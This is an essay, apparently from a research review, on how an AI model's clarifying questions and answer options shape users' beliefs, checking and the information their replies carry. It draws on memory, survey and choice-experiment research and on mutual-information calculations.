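In a 2014 meta-analysis, Blank and Launay reviewed experiments in which people were warned after receiving misinformation. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* summarises this line of research as showing that warnings reliably reduce the errors misinformation causes. A warning can say that some of the information may be wrong, or that its source is incompetent or untrustworthy. "Enlightenment", in which researchers tell participants what the experiment is really about while it is still going on, works especially well. In *Enlightenment beats prejudice*, Blank, Rutter and Armstrong (2019) used it to reverse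 distortions that social stereotypes had caused in people's memories of others.

The effect of a leading question also depends on who seems to be asking it. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed people slides of an accident and asked them leading questions. When the questions had no stated source, people "remembered" details that the questions had only presupposed. When the researchers attributed the questions to the defendant's lawyer, the effect disappeared. People apparently don't add a presupposition to their memory when they think the questioner wants to mislead them.

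Consumer researchers found something similar with questions about what people intend to do, which can themselves change what people do. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) reports that people adjusted their behaviour if they saw the question as an attempt to persuade them and had enough mental capacity to spare. Telling people that the question was meant to persuade them also weakened its effect. Without a warning, the influence seems to be mostly automatic, according to *Asking Questions Can Change Choice Behavior* (Fitzsimons and Williams, 2000).

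These results suggest that users may be least protected against an assistant that seems neutral. A shopper who knows that a shop's chatbot is there to sell headphones can discount its questions. A coding assistant has no obvious motive to mislead anyone about passwords, and usually isn't trying to, so its users have little reason to be suspicious when it makes a mistake.

A warning also works better when people have something else to base their answer on. The witness to an accident can ignore the question and try to remember the slides, as many post-warnings tell people to do. Judgements are harder to correct when people have no such alternative. The 2002 review describes experiments in which people judged something by how easily examples came to mind. People relied on this ease less if researchers discredited it as a cue beforehand, but it continued to affect their judgements if researchers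 discredited it after people had experienced it.

An assistant that learns about Google login could therefore say, "I was wrong to assume that the app would store passwords." This gives the user a specific belief to drop, and it may be enough because the user can check that belief against their own plans. A correction would probably help less if the user's idea of a reasonable session length came from the assistant's mention of 90 days, so the assistant would do better not to name a number in the first place. Someone who has picked up a false memory from a chatbot's questions might still benefit from a warning, though the post-warning studies didn't use an AI interviewer.

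### Less checking after clarifying questions

The questions in these experiments were misleading, absurd or loaded. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied useful questions. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as buying a smart lock or planning an overnight trip to New York. The assistant asked half the participants two clarifying questions before making recommendations, and asked the other half none.

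Each task had three parts, each with a firm requirement and a preference that the participant could choose. For the smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was whether to fit the lock oneself or have somebody else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, with two options per question, and its recommendations followed the participant's choices. For people who answered no questions, the researchers chose the preferences at random.

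Two of the three recommendations each person received broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by checking the recommendation against them. They could accept the recommendation as it was or say what they wanted changed.

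| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| All recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct ones accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty ones accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" my requirements and preferences, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

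All the differences in the table were statistically significant. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied, but they didn't report trusting the assistant more. They seem to have felt this task was under control, without thinking more highly of the assistant in general.

Among people who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when the fault was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. The 43 per cent is close to the 39 per cent for people who had answered no questions. People were also less likely to describe the fault when writing a request if the assistant had asked about that part (23 against 37 per cent).

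People acted on a narrower range of problems, which can look like narrowed attention. They had thought about installation and told the assistant how they wanted it done. When the recommendation mentioned their choice, they may have treated installation as settled and not checked the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people feel understood when they answer a question and see their answer in the result, much as they do in conversation.

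They offer two other explanations. People who had answered questions got recommendations that fitted their preferences, so they may have accepted more of them because the recommendations were better. Requests for a change based on personal preference did fall, from 19 to 11 per cent of recommendations. People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced them to the topic. That familiarity could account for part of the time saved, but it doesn't by itself explain why they felt less need to double-check.

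With questions, people accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. Overall, they were no worse at telling the two apart. They accepted correct recommendations 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points without questions. Accepting more recommendations saves time when the assistant is usually right, but it is risky when one missed requirement can spoil the result.

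When the researchers revealed the planted faults at the end, participants said they had noticed 45 per cent of them. They had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 per cent of those cases, and in 90 per cent of the cases where they had only suspected a problem. Participants may have misremembered what they noticed, but the pattern suggests that vague doubt rarely leads to an objection.

The experiment has several limits. The tasks carried no real consequences, the recommendations were only about 200 words long, and every fault broke a stated requirement. The researchers chose this kind of fault because, in a pilot with 21 people, 6 had found a broken requirement and only 1 had found a factual error. They had also screened the questions for usefulness, and worse questions might have made people more suspicious.

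For an answerer's control, the experiment's most important limitations are that it always paired the questions with personalised recommendations and never compared versions with and without an opt-out. It therefore shows an effect that "Other" or "doesn't apply" would have to offset, but not whether either would. An "Other" field could even strengthen the effect, because someone who has typed a careful paragraph about installation might feel better understood than someone who pressed a button, and check the delivery date even less.

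### Which replies could undo which effects?

None of these experiments compared the five ways of pushing back, so the table below is an inference from how each effect seems to work.

| Reply | A belief the question planted | A changed standard of judgement | Narrowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the premise | Best chance, if the user gives the correct fact | Little effect | Little effect |
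| Give an unlisted answer | May strengthen it | Helps if the user had decided beforehand | Widens the answers but not the topic |
| Ask for or offer a rewording | Can expose the assumption or replace it | Removes the number from later questions | Helps if the new question covers more |
| Redirect | Leaves it in place | Little effect | Best chance |
| Decline | Leaves it in place | Avoids committing to a number | Little effect |

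Rejecting a premise should work best on a planted belief because a belief can be true or false. The user can say that the library has no security problems or, better, also look for a report that would settle the matter. The innuendo studies suggest that some suspicion may remain if the user has only the denial.

None of the five is likely to do much to reduce the influence of a number the user has already read. A user could ask the assistant to repeat the question without the 90 days, but they would still remember the number. Before choosing, they would do better to look for an independent standard, such as how long similar apps keep people logged in.

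A user can redirect attention only to something they already have in mind, such as the test in "Fix the failing test first." A user whose attention has narrowed doesn't know what they are overlooking, much as people given a list of four national problems didn't name a fifth. In the smart-lock task, nothing was wrong with the question about installation, so participants had no reason to reject it, reword it or change the subject. They needed a reason to look at the deadline again after they had answered.

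Zheng and colleagues propose putting that reason into the conversation. The assistant could ask the user to compare its finished plan with the requirements, or it could check more carefully the parts of its own work it had asked about. A follow-up such as "Does everything look right?" would probably just get another yes. Asking "The lock arrives in two weeks. Is that soon enough?" points the user to the delivery date, but an assistant able to ask that has probably already found the fault.

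A larger version of the experiment could test the opt-out directly. One group would choose between the two options, another would also have an "Other" field, and a third would state the same preferences in its first message without being asked anything. If the third group checked as little as the first, personalised recommendations would be the more likely cause. If it checked more, that would mean answering questions makes people less careful, and the "Other" group would show whether writing their own answers helps.

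## How much information is lost when answerers may reject or change a question?

Offering an opt-out such as "Neither" can increase or reduce how much an assistant learns from each reply, depending on who uses it. A designer might leave it off the menu to get more definite answers, since "Neither" seems less useful than "Postgres". But if some users pick Postgres only because they have to pick something, the assistant can't fully rely on that answer from anyone.

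### Measuring a reply in bits

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The information that a reply carries about what somebody wants, called mutual information, is

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

S is what the answerer wants and Y is their reply. H(Y) is how hard the reply is to predict. H(Y|S) is how hard it is to predict for someone who already knows what the answerer wants, so it measures the part of the reply that is due to chance. For a set of possible replies, H is the sum of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each reply.

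Suppose an assistant asks many users whether to store passwords in Postgres or MongoDB. In this invented example, 40 per cent want Postgres, 30 per cent want MongoDB, 20 per cent want a database that isn't listed, and for 10 per cent the question doesn't apply because people will log in with Google. If the menu has only the two databases, the 30 per cent who want neither have to pick at random. Half of them add to each total, so 55 per cent of replies are "Postgres" and 45 per cent are "MongoDB":

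H(Y) = 0.55 × 0.862 + 0.45 × 1.152 = 0.99

For the 70 per cent who want a listed database, the reply is certain once we know what they want. For the other 30 per cent, it is a coin toss:

H(Y|S) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

I(S;Y) = 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69 bits

Now add "neither" to the menu and suppose that everybody uses it honestly. The replies split 40, 30 and 30, and none of them is due to chance:

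I(S;Y) = 0.4 × 1.322 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 1.57 bits

If people who say "neither" also give a reason, the assistant can tell those who want another database from those who don't need one. The replies then split 40, 30, 20 and 10:

I(S;Y) = 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.85 bits

Letting people answer "neither" when they mean it therefore more than doubles the information in a reply. If they have to pick a database from the menu, everyone names one, but 15 of every 55 people who say "Postgres" don't want it, and the assistant can't tell which people those are.

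An open answer can be even more informative. If the 20 per cent who want another database are evenly divided among four alternatives, naming the database adds two bits for each of these users. That averages 0.4 bits over all users, bringing the total to 2.25 bits.

### When people use "neither" badly

Some people will say "neither" to avoid comparing two databases, which is a form of satisficing. The option quickly loses value if people who want one of the listed databases sometimes do this.

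| Share of people wanting a listed database who say "neither" | Information per reply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.57 bits |
| 10% | 1.24 bits |
| 20% | 1.04 bits |
| 30% | 0.87 bits |
| 42% | 0.69 bits |

If 42 per cent of the people who want Postgres or MongoDB say "neither" anyway, the replies are about 23 per cent "Postgres", 17 per cent "MongoDB" and 59 per cent "neither". About half the people saying "neither" then want one of the two databases. The entropy of the replies, H(Y), is 1.37 bits, but 0.69 bits of that is due to chance, which leaves about as much information as the forced menu gave.

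People can also fail to use the option when they should. The unpaid students Speckmann and Unkelbach tested rejected 44 per cent of faulty questions and 11 per cent of sound ones. If users did the same, and those who missed the problem picked a database at random, a reply would carry 0.71 bits, barely more than the forced menu's 0.69.

That is probably too pessimistic, because someone who wants SQLite can easily see it isn't listed. If only the Google-login users miss the problem as often as the students did, and everyone who wants another database says "neither", the figure is 1.07 bits. The option is still clearly useful, but much less than if everyone used it perfectly.

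### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. Learning the reason for a "neither" adds only 0.28 bits on average, mainly because few people say "neither". But for a user with Google login, learning the reason might save a day of work on password pages. A designer who maximised bits could neglect a rare misunderstanding that wastes a lot of work.

The formula also assumes that the question doesn't change what people want. Suppose reading the menu persuades half of those who wanted an unlisted database that they want Postgres, and they choose it. If the other half answer "neither", a reply carries 1.49 bits about what people want after reading the menu, but 1.29 bits about what they wanted before. The larger figure is the right one if they learned that Postgres suits their project better, and the smaller one is right if the list merely made them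 forget SQLite.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the reply. Zheng and colleagues found that people checked an assistant's recommendations less after answering its questions. An assistant could learn more from a reply and still leave the user worse off if the user then misses a mistake elsewhere.

### Asking for a choice and then an opt-out

Market and health researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years. In a choice experiment, they ask people to choose between products or treatments that differ in price and other features, then work out from many choices how much each feature matters. They often add a "none" option because people can usually decline a product or treatment.

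According to *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006), a "none" option makes product-choice experiments more efficient and more like real shopping. It also lets researchers predict how many people will buy anything at all. But when someone chooses "none", researchers don't learn which product that person preferred.

In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014), 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes chose between lifestyle programmes 18 times, nine times with an opt-out and nine without. About 21 per cent opted out every time they could. Their opt-outs showed that none of the programmes appealed to them, but not which they disliked least.

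Some researchers don't let people opt out. *Preferences for private health insurance in China* describes a survey in which each person made 14 choices between two insurance plans and couldn't refuse both. Its designers worried that people would opt out to avoid a difficult decision, and that opting out would reveal little about which features they preferred.

Brazell and colleagues tested a compromise called dual response, in which people first have to choose one of the products and then choose again with "none" available. *Preventing rheumatoid arthritis* describes a survey that used this format. The survey told people to imagine a 60 per cent risk of developing the disease within five years. They chose between treatment A and treatment B, and then between the one they preferred and no treatment.

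The database example shows when dual response helps. Suppose 42 per cent of the people who want a listed database opt out to avoid effort, but answer honestly when they first have to choose between the two listed databases. Each reply is then a pair, such as "Postgres, but I'd rather have neither". A pair carries 0.98 bits, compared with 0.69 for either the forced menu or the ordinary "neither" menu alone. If everyone used "neither" honestly, dual response would give 1.57 bits, the same as the ordinary menu, so the extra question would add nothing. Dual response therefore guards against people opting out too readily. It can't give less information than the forced menu, provided people answer the first part as they would have without the second.

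In real choice experiments, it can also help when people opt out honestly. Someone who wouldn't buy either of two phones may still prefer one, and a manufacturer wants to know which. But a user who doesn't need a database probably has no preference between databases worth recording.

Brazell and colleagues found little sign that forcing a choice distorts what people say. In two experiments, adding or removing a "none" option mostly didn't change the relative popularity of the other options. People also seemed to choose "none" more because the options were unattractive than because the decision was hard. This weakens the insurance researchers' first reason for leaving out the option, and dual response addresses the second.

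Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that offering a no-choice option changes how people decide, even when they don't select it. Perhaps people who can refuse consider whether each option is good enough, while people who can't refuse only compare the options. If so, the two answers in a dual-response question don't measure quite the same thing.

Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that people seemed to consider their budget when deciding whether they would really buy a product, but not when first choosing a favourite. A statistical model that allowed for this difference gave estimates about 30 per cent more efficient than a standard model of single responses. The standard model also overestimated the prices that companies would charge in a competitive market.

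A review of health-screening research, *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, strongly recommends dual response when people can opt out. The reason is much the same as in the database calculation, that many people offered an immediate opt-out might not seriously weigh the options.

Dual response is riskier when the problem is a false premise. For example, it makes the user choose where to store passwords before letting them say that there won't be any. By then the user has gone along with the premise once, and may find it harder to notice that it's false. An assistant could reasonably ask for a favourite first and allow a refusal afterwards when the question is about taste, but if a question rests on an untested assumption, it should ask about the assumption first.

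### Choosing questions that people can answer

An asker can also avoid many refusals by asking better questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied this with robots that learn how a person wants them to move. The robot shows two movements and asks which is better. From the answers, it estimates how much the person cares about features such as speed and distance from obstacles.

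Volume removal, a popular method at the time, chose the question whose answer was expected to rule out the most possible preferences. Bıyık and colleagues proved that its formula gives the highest score to a question with two identical options. This is because the formula favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, even when those answers won't be useful. In less extreme cases, the robot might ask whether someone prefers its arm to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could judge.

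Mutual information avoids this mistake. When the two options are identical, H(Y) is one bit because the robot can't predict the reply. H(Y|S) is also one bit, because even someone who knew the person's preferences couldn't predict it. The mutual information is the difference between the two, so it is zero. The best questions are ones that the person can answer with certainty but whose answers the robot can't predict.

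Fifteen people watched two simulations and 12 watched a real robot. Everyone answered 15 questions from each of the two methods, in random order. Participants found the questions chosen by mutual information easier to answer. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also tried adding an "about equal" reply, though only with simulated people. In their model, people are more likely to give this reply when the options differ less. If one option is better by one unit on the model's scale, a simulated person who is forced to choose picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time. With "about equal" available, they pick the worse one 12 per cent of the time, the better one 50 per cent and "about equal" 38 per cent. If the robot knows that the options differ by one unit but not which is better, the expected information rises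 from 0.16 to 0.18 bits. The gain is modest because "about equal" replaces many correct choices as well as wrong ones.

A reply of "about equal" can be informative because it suggests that the difference is small. When the researchers made the robot ignore these replies, it learned more slowly in three of the four simulated tasks. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral replies when they ranked AI models' values, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. Some of the information loss that seems to come from offering a neutral option may come from the asker discarding the replies.

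Their method also decides when to stop asking. It subtracts a penalty for each question from the information the robot expects to gain, and stops when even the best question's penalty is larger than its expected gain. A coding assistant could use this rule to help decide who should get a follow-up question. In the database example, asking everybody why they chose their answer would gain 0.28 bits per person, since only the reasons for "neither" add information. Asking only the people who say "neither" would gain 0.92 bits per question. If the designer sets the penalty at half a bit, the assistant should ask only the people who say "neither". The designer still has to choose the penalty, because the formula doesn't determine how much a user's time is worth.

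Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this approach depends on a good model of the person. A robot that assumes every question has a sensible answer can judge which questions are easy to answer, but not which are based on a false premise.

### What an asker can learn from silence

Active learning researchers study programs that choose which examples a person should label, such as emails to mark as spam or not spam. The person may sometimes abstain, and the program then has to decide how to interpret the abstention.

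In the simplest case, the program learns nothing about an example when a person abstains. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017) describes labellers with a "knowledge blind spot", a subject they can't answer questions about. To waste fewer questions, the program estimates how likely the person is to abstain and uses this estimate when picking the next example. In the experiments of a later version, *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019), such programs did well compared with ordinary active learning at various rates of abstention. Similarly, if a user has skipped three questions about databases, an assistant could decide the fourth itself or ask about something the user knows.

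In other cases, the abstention itself provides information. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, 2016) covers labellers who can abstain or give wrong answers. If they abstain more often on borderline cases, a program can find the border from their abstentions alone.

Suppose an assistant asks someone how long users may stay logged in. The person quickly says that two days is fine and 90 is too long, but can't decide about 20 or 25. These responses show roughly where the limit is, even though the questions closest to it went unanswered. Pressing for a yes or no at 20 days would mostly produce a guess.

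Both kinds of program assume that there is a correct label and that the person failed to supply it. But someone whose app has no passwords skips the password question because no answer would be correct. If a user skipped a database question for the same reason, an assistant that treated the skip as a blind spot would choose a database itself, and one that treated it as a borderline case would conclude that the user likes Postgres and MongoDB about equally. The assistant needs some way to check whether the question applies before it uses either method.

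### Yes–no and open questions from a language model

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a language model learns from different kinds of questions. GPT-4 spent five minutes learning each person's preferences and then predicted that person's judgments. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses software should accept.

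GPT-4 asked some people open questions and others yes–no questions. A third group judged examples that GPT-4 made up, such as an article or email address. For comparison, some people only wrote a short description of their preferences, and some in the article task labelled existing examples.

The researchers scored each prediction by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of "yes" at 0.8, the prediction scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. They also measured how quickly this score improved during the five minutes, so a method that took longer to collect the same information did worse.

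All three kinds of question improved predictions over asking nothing, although for email addresses only the questions about made-up examples had a statistically significant effect. GPT-4's questions beat people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final predictions, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes–no questions did better than the descriptions on every topic, but the bread question had too few participants to be sure of this. For articles, open questions did especially well and clearly beat the two methods that used existing examples.

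People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, particularly with yes–no questions and examples. The written descriptions also left things out or got them wrong. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A free answer loses information when people don't yet know what they want or can't say it.

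People could type whatever they liked in reply to these yes–no questions. When GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains or special characters, one person accepted subdomains and the underscore but not the plus sign. Another, asked about political articles, replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read about it. Yes and no buttons would have lost both details. The good results for yes–no questions therefore support asking easy questions and letting people reply freely, and don't show that free replies are unnecessary.

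Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed what people wanted, because such a change would violate the assumption behind the mutual-information formula. They compared judgments by people who had answered GPT-4's questions with judgments by people who had only written descriptions, and found no sign of a change. But each combination of topic and method had only 20 to 30 participants, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. The experiment used a model from 2023, and newer models may ask better questions and make better use of the answers.

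### Do richer answers lead to better decisions?

AI interviewers can follow up on an open answer, which usually gets people to say more. In an experiment with 151 people, *From Prompts to Probes* found that follow-ups based on what each person had said led to longer answers that covered more themes. But a longer answer doesn't necessarily contain more of what the asker needs to know. Someone could write three paragraphs about their experience with databases without mentioning that people will log in with Google.

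*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether follow-up questions help a language model predict people's decisions. It compared, for 26 people, interviews with follow-ups adapted to the person and interviews with four fixed follow-ups. The model's accuracy was 40.2 per cent with the adapted questions and 39.4 per cent with the fixed ones. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of the fixed questions to 4 in favour of the adapted ones, so adapting the questions is unlikely to give a large advantage. The interviews may have shown what people were like but not how they would choose.

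Some information may be lost because the software can't use everything in a reply. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) compared open questions with choices between pairs of options. When a language model made the predictions, open questions worked far better. The paper also tested a method that tracked the probability of each possible preference. This method couldn't process open answers, but it gained more from the pairs than the language model gained from switching to open questions. Mutual information limits how much an asker could learn from a reply, and a particular system may learn much less.

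Researchers who want to compare many people's open answers lose information in a similar way, because they have to sort the answers into a small number of categories, as *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) points out. In the database example, sorting them into "Postgres", "MongoDB" and "other" would reduce 2.25 bits to 1.57, no more than the menu with an honest "neither" provides. An assistant with one user doesn't have to sort answers, so it can use details that a survey would discard.

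Open answers also take more effort, and *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) notes that tired people drop out or give faster, poorer answers. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) warns that personalised follow-ups can lengthen a survey until it overwhelms people. However, *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) describes earlier research in which a conversational format reduced satisficing, or giving answers that are just good enough. A few good follow-ups may keep people interested, but many may tire them. Guven and colleagues suspected this kind of fatigue when students skipped their AI interviewer's questions.

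An AI system can ask fewer questions without learning less. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied clarifying questions in software projects and concluded that a good question must be about something that affects the result, and that the user must realistically be able to answer it. A small model trained to ask such questions matched GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, while asking 41 per cent fewer. The study covered only a single round of questions and used a language model to judge the results, so it doesn't show how users would react over a long project.

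Their two conditions are close to those in Bıyık and colleagues' formula for robots. The password question would meet both, because the choice of database matters and most users can name one. An assistant would need a third condition, that the question's premise is true or at least that the user can easily say it isn't.

### What each move gains and costs

The table applies these results to the five moves, with separate rows for asking for a rewording and offering one. Most entries are judgements about a typical coding assistant, not measurements.

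| Move | What the asker gains | What the asker loses | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the premise | Learns that no listed answer applies, and can drop related questions | Any ranking of the listed answers, and some certainty, since people sometimes reject sound questions | Ask what is true instead |
| Give an unlisted answer | Learns which answer the list left out | Easy comparison with other people's answers, and possibly a hidden objection to the premise | Repeat the answer back along with the premise, such as "So passwords go in SQLite?" |
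| Ask for a rewording | Avoids an answer to a misunderstood question | Time, with no answer yet | Define the unclear term and ask again in the same message |
| Offer a rewording | Learns what the user thinks the question should be | The answer to the original question, and comparability in a survey | Use the new question, and return to the old one only if the result depends on it |
| Redirect | Learns what the user considers more urgent | The answer, and any check on the premise | Save the question, and check its premise before asking again |
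| Decline | Avoids a random answer that looks like a real one | The reason, and any ranking of the options | Ask whether to choose for the user or fix the question; if it is only a matter of taste, ask which option they like better |
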